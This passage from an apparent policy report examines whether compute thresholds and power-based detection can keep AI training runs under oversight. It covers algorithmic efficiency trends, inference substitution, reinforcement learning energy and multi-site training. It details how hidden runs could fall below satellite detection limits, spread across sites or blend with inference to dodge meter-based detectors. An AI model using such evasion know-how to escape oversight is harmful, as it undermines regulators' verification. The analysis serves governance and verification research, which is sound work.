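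Hardware efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3 to 6. Together, these gains cut the power needed to reach a fixed capability by a factor of roughly 4 to 8 a year, if the run's duration and utilisation stay the same. Because the gains multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, where hardware accounts for between a sixth and a quarter of the total.

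The table follows a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, or 32 MW for 90 days.

| Years from now | Operations, if algorithms improve 3× a year | Power | Operations, if algorithms improve 6× a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32 MW | 10^26 | 32 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 7.6 MW | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.8 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.8 MW | 2.8 × 10^24 | 0.5 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 0.4 MW | 4.6 × 10^23 | 0.05 MW |

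Better hardware alone would bring this run below the 10 MW detection limit in about three and a half years. Adding algorithmic progress would shorten that to between seven and ten months. A 100 MW run, about the size one might expect at the largest sites, would fall below the limit in almost seven years with better hardware alone and in 13 to 19 months with both. A threshold meant to cover the same capability would have to fall tenfold every 15 to 25 months.

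A ban on runs above a fixed size would therefore slow the growth of capability without stopping it. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate that the most capable models gain 0.55 units a year on their scale, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With compute held constant, better algorithms would add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). Developers under such a ban would still make a gain as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 roughly every two years, unless the limit on compute also slowed the discovery of better algorithms.

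The table assumes that a developer always has the best algorithms of the day. It also assumes that these algorithms work as well in small runs as in large ones, which is doubtful for the bottom rows.

### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

Companies rarely publish how much compute their models took, so until recently outsiders could only estimate how much the leading developers had gained from better algorithms. Two companies released new evidence in late 2026.

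On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of OpenAI's own code. He proposed that companies agree not to go below certain loss values until they can monitor their models better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

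More compute also lowers loss, so these figures do not show how much of the acceleration came from algorithms. But because scaling laws have diminishing returns, steady growth in compute would flatten the line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports two doubts about the measurement. The sample of code is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which can shift the scores. That change dates from 2024, so it cannot explain a fall that began in 2026.

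Loss also doesn't reflect gains from later training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version of a capability index that uses the Rosetta Stone method. These scores come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply to OpenAI. The report adds that METR saw no matching acceleration in the capability index in 2026.

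Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a similar fall in the loss of Anthropic's own models. Three Claude models released between June 2024 and February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279. The loss was 0.250 for a model from April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, and 0.225 for an internal model from November. Anthropic and OpenAI use different test text, so only the trends are comparable.

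Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took considerably fewer. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he says has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, whereas Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute mattered more from 2012 to 2023. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26, even without limiting the pace of its research.

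California's and New York's laws do not define a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations as a frontier model. A company that has trained a larger model still counts as a frontier developer, so the laws may still cover Anthropic, but they do not require it to publish details of new models below the threshold. The threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, but some of them now fall below it.

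Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, drew that conclusion too. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, and that since June it had proposed 10^25 for large developers. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He also acknowledged that the disclosure would hurt Anthropic competitively. Anthropic therefore has little reason to invent a figure that helps its rivals and supports stricter rules on itself.

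Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would match the EU's. But that tenfold reduction would offset only 15 to 25 months of algorithmic progress, and a 10^25 run draws about 3 MW, too little for satellites to detect reliably.

### What the disclosure means for verification

The disclosure set off an argument the next day on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the disclosure very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Its example is Plan A, a proposal for an internationally monitored pause in which developers would publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that monitors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes fewer than 10^26 operations, unmonitored clusters may already be large enough, or may soon be. Another commenter concluded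 that hidden projects are easier than the plan's designers assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

Vladimir Nesov replied under backslashN's post that the damage depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. He pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, which he thinks means Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and perhaps Opus 5.0. He thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, took more compute. He supposes that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that the advances of 2026 cut the compute needed to a third. A developer would then still need 10^26 operations to match Fable 5.0, and more to match Fable 5.2.

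Nesov's estimates also show that fewer operations do not always mean a proportionally smaller site. He had guessed that Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, on about 50,000 H100s. If the true count is a quarter of that, he now thinks the run took about 25,000 H100s, which is half as many rather than a quarter. This is partly because Anthropic may have used 16-bit arithmetic, in which a chip performs fewer operations per second. An inspector looking for buildings would therefore find the site easier to spot than the lower operation count suggests.

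Nesov's reply weakens the claim that the dangerous day has already come, but the arithmetic above suggests that it is close. Satellites should find a 90-day run of 10^26 operations if the site's owner is not hiding it. If algorithms keep improving at the measured rates, however, the power needed to match that model will fall below 10 MW during 2027. The next generation of larger models will have new capabilities that need more compute, but the same process will apply to those a little later.

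### Who reaches a capability first

Falling compute requirements help every developer, including those with the most compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time. They write performance as a function of investment:

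performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Here f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, so everyone with access to the improvements gets more performance for the same spending.

"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" uses the example of a hypothetical Capability X and three developers with large, medium and small budgets. As efficiency improves, the developer with the largest budget reaches X first, followed by the medium one and finally an individual with a small budget. By then, the largest developer has moved on to something stronger. Efficiency gains can lower training costs quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

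If dangerous capabilities first appear at the largest developers, overseeing those developers gives governments a warning. Pilz, Heim and Brown claim only that this works "at least for a time", and the measured rates give a rough idea of how long. Chips deliver about 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year, which together with algorithmic gains makes a fixed capability 4 to 8 times cheaper annually. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would then reach the same capability 13 to 19 months later. Governments could use that period to test the leader's model, for instance, and to fix the software flaws it can find before weaker models find them. The delay may be less useful where attack is much easier than defence, as with biological weapons.

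The delay could lengthen because leading developers now keep their methods secret and have raised their spending faster than others. Smaller developers may lack the latest algorithms until these spread through leaks, staff who change jobs, or independent rediscovery. The delay could shorten if a company publishes a model's parameters, which gives everyone the capability at once, or if someone steals them, which gives it to the thief. The leader's advantage also shrinks where performance has a ceiling, because extra compute then improves performance little.

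Kaplan's disclosure complicates the model of Pilz, Heim and Brown, who assume that a leader turns its larger budget into a larger training run. If Anthropic stays at the frontier with runs below 10^26 operations, much of its advantage lies in its algorithms and in the compute it uses to find them. Someone who obtained those algorithms could match Anthropic's models with far less compute than Anthropic owns, so the access effect would work faster than a comparison of budgets suggests.

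### Gains that small runs may miss

Some algorithms help large runs more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models of different designs, including the transformer, which today's language models use, and the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. They measured how much compute each design needed to reach the same loss. At the smallest scale, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. It needed 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, and about 77 times as much at the compute levels of 2017.

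Most other improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as better optimisers and normalisation, gave roughly the same benefit at every scale and together improved efficiency less than tenfold. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data, both of which become more valuable as compute grows. They calculate a total gain of 3,360 times at that scale but less than 100 times for small runs, compared with the 22,000 times that Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated.

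If this pattern holds, a hobbyist or university with little compute benefits much less from algorithmic progress than a leading company does. The bottom rows of the table would also overstate a hidden developer's gains, because methods that work well at 10^26 operations may lose part of their advantage at 10^24.

But a hidden government run would not be small in this sense. Gundlach and colleagues' figure for 2023 is 1.3 × 10^22 operations, and a run at the EU's threshold is nearly 800 times larger. Their experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so their result for large runs is an extrapolation. They did not study reinforcement learning or improvements made after 2023.

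Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how to judge the effect of scale dependence over smaller differences in compute. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model. The gain appears to be a factor of 3.3. If the company ran the 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 operations, the result might match what the 2025 algorithms achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5. Most of the benefit remains because the compute differs only threefold.

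Davidson asked whether AI progress could speed up sharply without more chips, but the same reasoning applies to a developer working somewhat below the frontier. A developer with a third of the leader's compute would lose little of the gain from better algorithms, while one with a thousandth might lose most of it. Scale dependence therefore protects a compute threshold much better against the smallest developers than against a state with a 10 MW building.

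### Compute as a limit on research

Developers also need compute to discover better algorithms. Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning all use it. A count of the operations in a model's final training run leaves out those experiments. Gundlach and colleagues add that a method whose benefits appear only at scale may look useless in a small test, so a researcher without a large cluster could miss it. They suspect that algorithmic progress has been fast partly because compute budgets have grown about fourfold a year, and that limits on compute could slow this progress substantially.

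Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, is less optimistic about such limits. He estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. The compute behind the compute-intensive innovations doubled every year, but Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically. Both findings can be true if many useful ideas take little compute to find and a few of the most valuable take a lot. A cap would then delay those few while the others continued to accumulate. McCandlish expects AI systems to take over more of this research, which could speed it up even if training runs do not grow.

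A hidden project that starts from scratch is much easier to notice because it needs a large cluster for several years of experiments, as well as one for the final training run. A project that copies its methods from others can skip most of those experiments. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that when rules stop companies from training stronger models but not from improving their algorithms, the unused improvements pile up and can leak or be stolen. A thief would then need only enough chips for the training run.

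## Compute spent after pretraining: reinforcement learning and inference

After pretraining, a developer can still make a model much more capable by training it further or letting it compute for longer on each task. Compute thresholds count the further training but not the computation a finished model uses on a task. Both also use electricity in much the same way as serving customers does, which makes them harder to recognise from a power meter.

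### From GPT-4o to o1

Reinforcement learning of a language model runs in rounds. In each round, the model writes several responses to each of many prompts, a program or another model scores them, and the training process uses the scores to adjust the model before the next round. Since 2024, developers have used this method to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

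A trained model can use extra compute in two ways, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls sequential and parallel. Sequential scaling lengthens a single line of reasoning, so the model can work in steps and correct its mistakes. Parallel scaling produces many independent attempts, from which a checker picks the best or a vote picks the most common answer.

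OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, showed how much reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can together improve a model. In a 2025 essay written with Google DeepMind's policy researchers, Epoch AI compared o1 with GPT-4o, the ordinary model OpenAI had probably built it from. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems of a mathematics test. Epoch AI thought the reasoning training had probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that spending the same amount on more pretraining would have barely changed the scores. But o1 also reasoned for longer on each question, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from training.

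When lawmakers drafted the EU AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of training compute. Epoch AI found in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Performance gains may not keep pace. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) cites reports that xAI spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, roughly 10^26 operations, and sees no large improvement from it.

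### Trading training for inference

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) measures how far inference can replace training. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla is a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which proposes a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. The paper groups models by training compute and compares how many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with 10^24 needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. The paper gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, which does not match its token counts.

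The increase in operations is smaller, because a smaller model uses fewer operations per token. If both models were sized according to scaling laws for their training compute, the smaller one would have about a third as many parameters. Writing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, according to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues. The smaller model would use about 3 × 10^17 operations to reach the score and the larger one about 6 × 10^16, a difference of 2.3 × 10^17. The smaller training run saved 9 × 10^24 operations, so its owner could do a task of this size about 40 million times before the extra inference used up the saving.

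A company with hundreds of millions of users would soon pass that point, so it has good reason to train the larger model. A group that wants a few difficult tasks done would never pass it and could train the smaller model, in a 90-day run that draws 0.3 MW instead of 3 MW. Ord makes a related point that a model is less worth stealing if it needs a lot of inference and the thief wants to serve many customers, because the thief still has to pay for the inference. Someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon needs high performance on only a few tasks, and heavy inference lets more models reach that level.

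Extra inference can substitute for training compute only up to a point. Ord worries that a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times more inference. Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate, 14 to 25 times more inference for each tenfold saving in training compute, implies a similar figure of roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times for a thousandfold saving. But in his data, scores stop rising once a model has used enough tokens, and models with more training compute score higher at every token budget, so the smaller model would reach its ceiling first. The ceiling also depends on the task. He compared two OpenAI models released together, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained five times as much from extra tokens on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on a test of using tools to help customers.

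These results cover a few tests, mostly in science and mathematics, and the training compute figures for most commercial models are estimates by outsiders. The results also leave out repeated attempts, which may raise the ceiling.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured how the ceiling moves as models improve. Its *More compute, more capability* (2026) tests agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using software tools, under token budgets from small to very large. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in a set of hacking exercises only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

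Across 78 of these exercises and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI found that the tokens needed rise with the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. Given 2.5 million tokens per task, the most capable models could reliably finish hacking tasks that take a person about two hours, and given 50 million, tasks of about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, which suggests that the limits Ruiloba Portilla found are receding. On a test of health advice, though, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, and AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work.

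### What the legal counts leave out

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU AI Act, President Biden's revoked executive order and the British government's voluntary code, and found that none bases a duty on inference compute. California's and New York's laws don't count inference compute either. According to Ord, the EU's code of practice does ask developers to account for inference when they assess a model. This makes the assessments more thorough but doesn't change which developers have to do them.

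Epoch AI identifies three uses of compute that improve a model but are often left out of counts of its training compute.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student learns more per operation than it would from ordinary data because it builds on the teacher's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Most rules count only the student's own training run. At DistilBERT's ratio, which may not hold for much larger models, a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 operations could produce a student trained with 9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold. A company that trained both would still have to report the teacher, so leaving the teacher's compute out of the student's count matters more when the teacher belongs to someone else.

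Developers also use models to write training data. Generating this data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model. The EU counts this compute, but Biden's order did not. The third omission involves reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning. Developers may generate millions of responses to train one, and none of the rules that Epoch AI examined counts the compute this takes.

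Counting only the final training run can miss most of the compute used to develop a model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) found that 82% of the 8.34 million chip-hours used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, went to experiments, failed runs and trials of different settings.

Developers can also use inference to train models. Ord describes a loop in which a developer gives a model extra inference to improve its answers, trains a new model to answer equally well without it, and repeats the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way, and within three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Ord knew of no laboratory that had made the loop work for language models. But producing the training data is getting much cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla found that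 the cost of reaching a fixed score on a standard set of tests fell by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging gave very different rates.

### Lawful load and the energy cost of reinforcement learning

Serving customers takes a lot of electricity, and no threshold restricts it. According to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, Google attributed 60% of its machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021 to inference. That was well before reasoning models multiplied the tokens in each answer. As usage grows, any one regulated training run is likely to take a smaller share of a company's electricity. Ord writes that a company can spread inference over many places more easily than pretraining, so governments can learn less about new models by watching the biggest data centres.

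Reinforcement learning makes the energy signal larger but harder to interpret. Most of its electricity goes into generating responses, which is inference. Morrison and colleagues found that generating responses took 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model. The responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens and were generated in many rounds.

A chip generates text one token at a time and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so it performs few operations for the power it draws. The Olmo figures allow a rough estimate. The training stage processed about 18.7 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it about six, so the stage took roughly 5 × 10^21 operations. It used about 97,000 H100-hours, which means the chips ran at about 1.4% of their peak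 speed, compared with the 40% typical of pretraining. Each operation therefore used about thirty times as much electricity as in an efficient pretraining run.

A frontier developer would almost certainly run reinforcement learning more efficiently than a research institute. But even if it were ten times as efficient as the Olmo team, each operation in reinforcement learning would still take about three times as much electricity as one in pretraining. A run of 10^26 operations split evenly between the two would then draw about 64 MW over 90 days, compared with 32 MW if all the operations were pretraining. For a fixed number of operations, a move towards reinforcement learning therefore makes a run easier to detect by its power draw. Reaching a given capability may still take less total energy, since each operation in reinforcement learning can add more ability than one in pretraining.

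### Does reinforcement learning keep the rhythm?

An inspector at a known site has a different problem. The meter-based method described earlier relies on the regular pulse of synchronous training, which inference lacks. Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference in a way that depends on how the developer arranges the work.

*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) describes three arrangements used on Nvidia chips. In the simplest, all the chips generate responses, then all of them train on those responses, and the cycle repeats. The usual pulse probably appears during training and disappears during generation. In the second, one group of chips generates responses and another trains, but each waits for the other to finish. In the third, the groups overlap, so one keeps generating responses while the other trains on earlier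 ones.

Olmo 3 overlapped response generation with training, but its training chips still spent about 75% of their time waiting for responses. They drew 130 to 220 watts each, against about 600 for the chips generating responses. Generation took 87% of the energy, so the training chips used at most 13%. Even at a site that did only this kind of reinforcement learning, the pulsing part of the load would therefore be smaller than any run on which Kimpson and colleagues tested their detector, since each of those runs took at least a fifth of a site's load.

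When a whole site alternates between generating text and training, its power use may also rise and fall in a slower cycle. That cycle may be too slow for the detector, and energy-saving software may make it fainter. By lowering chips' clock frequencies, Sharma and colleagues cut the energy the chips used per token by as much as 28%, with almost no loss of speed. In their example, power fell in every phase, and more during training than during text generation.

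Nobody appears to have tested whether a power meter can recognise reinforcement learning. Kimpson and colleagues left it out of their simulations and excluded runs that do not proceed in synchronised steps. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a collection of power recordings from AI chips, uses fine-tuning to represent all training. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among the kinds of training they ran, although they did hide training among 2 to 20 times as much inference. Their classifier still detected 87 to 100% of cases when they left this disguise and a related one out of its training examples. This is encouraging, but the classifier uses measurements of memory use and data traffic from inside the chips, which an external power meter cannot provide.

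The experiment would not be hard to run, since Sharma and colleagues have already recorded power phase by phase on 32 H100s. Until someone runs it at a larger scale, inspectors should not assume that a site without a pulse in its power draw is only serving customers. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari warned that training and inference may come to look too alike for regulators to rely on the distinction.

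### Proposals to count inference

The law could set a lower threshold for models that can make good use of heavy inference. Ord suggests covering any model pretrained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model above a smaller figure, such as 10^24, that its developers have trained to reason at length. He concedes that this would complicate the rule and blur the clear line that makes a threshold useful. It would also cover models whose pretraining needs only 0.3 MW.

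MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and post-training above 10^23. At the efficiency of the Olmo work, 10^23 operations of reinforcement learning over 90 days would take about 900 H100s and 1 MW. That is thirty times the power of a pretraining run of the same size, but a tenth of the smallest power draw that satellites can reliably find.

A more basic problem with a threshold on inference itself is that, unlike training compute, the volume of inference is unknown before release, because it depends on how many customers use the model and what they ask. Suppose a service answers a billion questions a day with 500 tokens each, using a model of the size that scaling laws recommend for 10^25 training operations. Its inference will pass 10^25 operations in about five weeks, even if every question is harmless. A 50-million-token hacking task would make up a ten-thousandth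 of one day's traffic. A limit on total inference would therefore catch popular products but miss a dangerous use of the same model.

Regulators could instead look at the compute spent on each task or by each customer. Ansari's review of four large providers found that all four already count tokens for every request, because they bill by the token. But a regulator would have to oversee a huge number of automated requests, whereas checks on training concern a few large customers with long jobs. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy, and a user could split a task among several accounts. Measuring inference by its electricity use is much further from being practical, because none of the four providers reports the energy used by a request.

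Token counts are also reliable only if the provider reports them honestly. Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters can run it on their own chips, where no provider counts the tokens. Ansari rated 20 ways to govern inference and found none of them adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

Regulators could also keep training compute as the trigger and test each model with a large token budget, as AISI now does. Ord notes that California's law, unlike the EU's, cannot cover a model based on its capabilities. Tests with large token budgets are expensive, and AISI is trying to predict their results from cheaper runs. They also require the developer to hand over the model, so they cannot reveal a hidden one.

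## Training spread over many sites

The power estimates so far assume that all of a run's chips are at one site. Developers have strong technical reasons to keep the chips together, but newer training methods weaken those reasons. A developer who can split a run among many sites needs less power at each, and some sites may fall below 10 MW, the level at which satellites begin to miss them.

### Why chips usually sit together

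In ordinary synchronous training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and exchange gradients after every step to keep the copies identical. A gradient is a list with one number for each parameter, showing how to change that parameter to reduce the error.

Sites training a model together have to exchange large amounts of data. For a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3, one gradient in 32-bit numbers takes up 2.7 terabytes. Over a consumer internet connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, a single exchange would take eight days and the whole training run 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). One rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips has external connections nearly 500,000 times as fast.

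### Exchanging updates less often

The simplest remedy is to exchange less often. In local SGD, which dates from the early 1990s, each group trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, usually written H, before the groups average their parameters. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the basic method of adjusting a model slightly after each batch of data.) Averaging every 100 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic a hundredfold. But the groups train on different data, so their copies drift apart, and the averaged model can be worse than one from ordinary training.

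Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a better way to combine the copies in 2023. Their method, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), first works out how far each group has moved during a round:

outer gradient = average over all groups of (shared parameters at the start of the round − the group's parameters after H steps)

A second optimiser then treats this average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared parameters, from which every group starts the next round. Its momentum carries part of each update over into the next, which gives much better models than plain averaging. Douillard and colleagues went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, but the early tests of DiLoCo covered models of no more than 1.1 billion parameters.

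Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured how the method behaves as models grow. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters in one, two, four or eight groups that exchanged updates every 30 steps, and compared the loss with that of ordinary training on the same amount of data. With eight groups, the loss was 3.9% higher for the smallest model but only 1.1% higher for the largest. They then fitted scaling laws and used them to choose the settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. At 10 billion, the loss was 0.2% lower than in ordinary training with two groups and 0.3% higher with four. The increase with four groups was also 0.3% at 2.4 billion, so it may have stopped shrinking, although they did not tune the larger models individually.

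Even a 1% loss penalty matters, because doubling the compute lowers loss by only about 3% on the fitted curve. A loss 1.1% higher is therefore equivalent to wasting about a fifth of the run's compute.

The saving in traffic is much larger. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model of 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. For the chips to spend half their time computing, ordinary training needed a connection of 126.5 gigabits a second. Training needed 2 gigabits a second when the sites exchanged updates every 100 steps, and 0.7 when they did so every 300 steps.

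DiLoCo still required all groups to finish a round together, so one broken group held up the rest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). They divided the model into 24 fragments, and at every step the groups send one fragment to a central program while they continue training. The program waits briefly, then merges whatever has arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data. A group that drops out can rejoin later.

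The researchers tested the decoupled system with eight groups, training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The model averaged 69.8% on seven text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training, and its training used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year, the decoupled system did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The real experiments used on the order of a thousand chips and models of at most 9 billion parameters.

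Google's main aim was reliability, but Douillard and colleagues also mixed two generations of Google's chips in one training run without harming the model. They suggest that developers could use spare chips of different ages at distant sites. A developer who can do that depends less on any single large site.

### Training over the internet

Several small companies have used such methods to train models over ordinary internet connections. Prime Intellect trained an early one, INTELLECT-1, on up to 14 groups of eight H100s. The groups alternated between about 38 minutes of training and more than eight minutes of exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 82% of the time.

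In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model with far shorter pauses. Up to 20 groups took part at once, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Each group trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then sent a compressed update. From every block of 4,096 numbers, it sent only the 64 largest, each as a 2-bit value with a 12-bit address. This made the update 146 times smaller than sending every number at 32 bits. Each group added what it had left out to its next update, so the information was delayed but mostly not lost. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, and the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

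The model is respectable but dated. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had almost twice as much training data. On HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, it scored 80.6% and Llama scored 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues note that the models differ in data and training recipe, so these scores don't isolate the effect of spreading the chips out. In his AI research newsletter, *ImportAI 449*, Jack Clark describes it as a standard model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

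A larger model followed in mid-2026. Steffen Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that his company, Macrocosmos, split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 consecutive parts and put each part on a single A100. The run used 48 chips, enough for three copies of the model, in five American data centres. They trained about 65% as fast as they would have in one place. But Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days because of its cost, so Orion-100B used roughly 1/700 as much compute as Covenant-72B.

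The table gives the compute of each run as 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest test by Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | up to 4 |
| Largest test by Douillard and colleagues | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 8 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | up to 20 |
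| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 3 |

Covenant-72B therefore used about a twentieth of the EU's compute threshold and a two-hundredth of California's. If each chip drew 2 kW of IT power, as estimated for the Blackwell chips at Abilene, a group of eight would draw about 16 kW and all 20 groups about 320 kW.

A modest ordinary cluster can still handle a much larger training run. In August 2026, Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a model with 535 billion parameters, of which only 23 billion are active for any one token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls this the largest open and live training run in history. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the project expects the run to take 2.7 × 10^24 operations on 11 racks of GB200 chips over about three months.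 That is more than five times the compute of Covenant-72B and well above the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The racks would need only about 2 MW of facility power, so a run of that size would not need many sites to avoid detection by satellite.

### Companies that link large campuses

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two practices that are often confused in policy debates. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several distant sites. In decentralised training, many contributors pool their chips without a central coordinator. Covenant-72B's training was partly decentralised in this sense.

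Large companies have adopted distributed training mainly because they can't get enough electricity in one place. Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* reported in 2024 that Google was linking three sites about 15 miles apart in Iowa and Nebraska with a fourth about 50 miles away, to form a gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026. An industry analyst quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says Microsoft has signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres. Smaller firms now sell the same arrangement. StorageReview's *WhiteFiber's Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster* reports that the cloud company WhiteFiber joined two clusters of H200 chips 52 miles apart and offers them to customers who outgrow one site's power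 or space.

These companies can use fast private fibre, so they don't have to accept the losses of low-communication training. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips split between two data centres 1,000 km apart, at more than 96% of the speed it had achieved at a single site.

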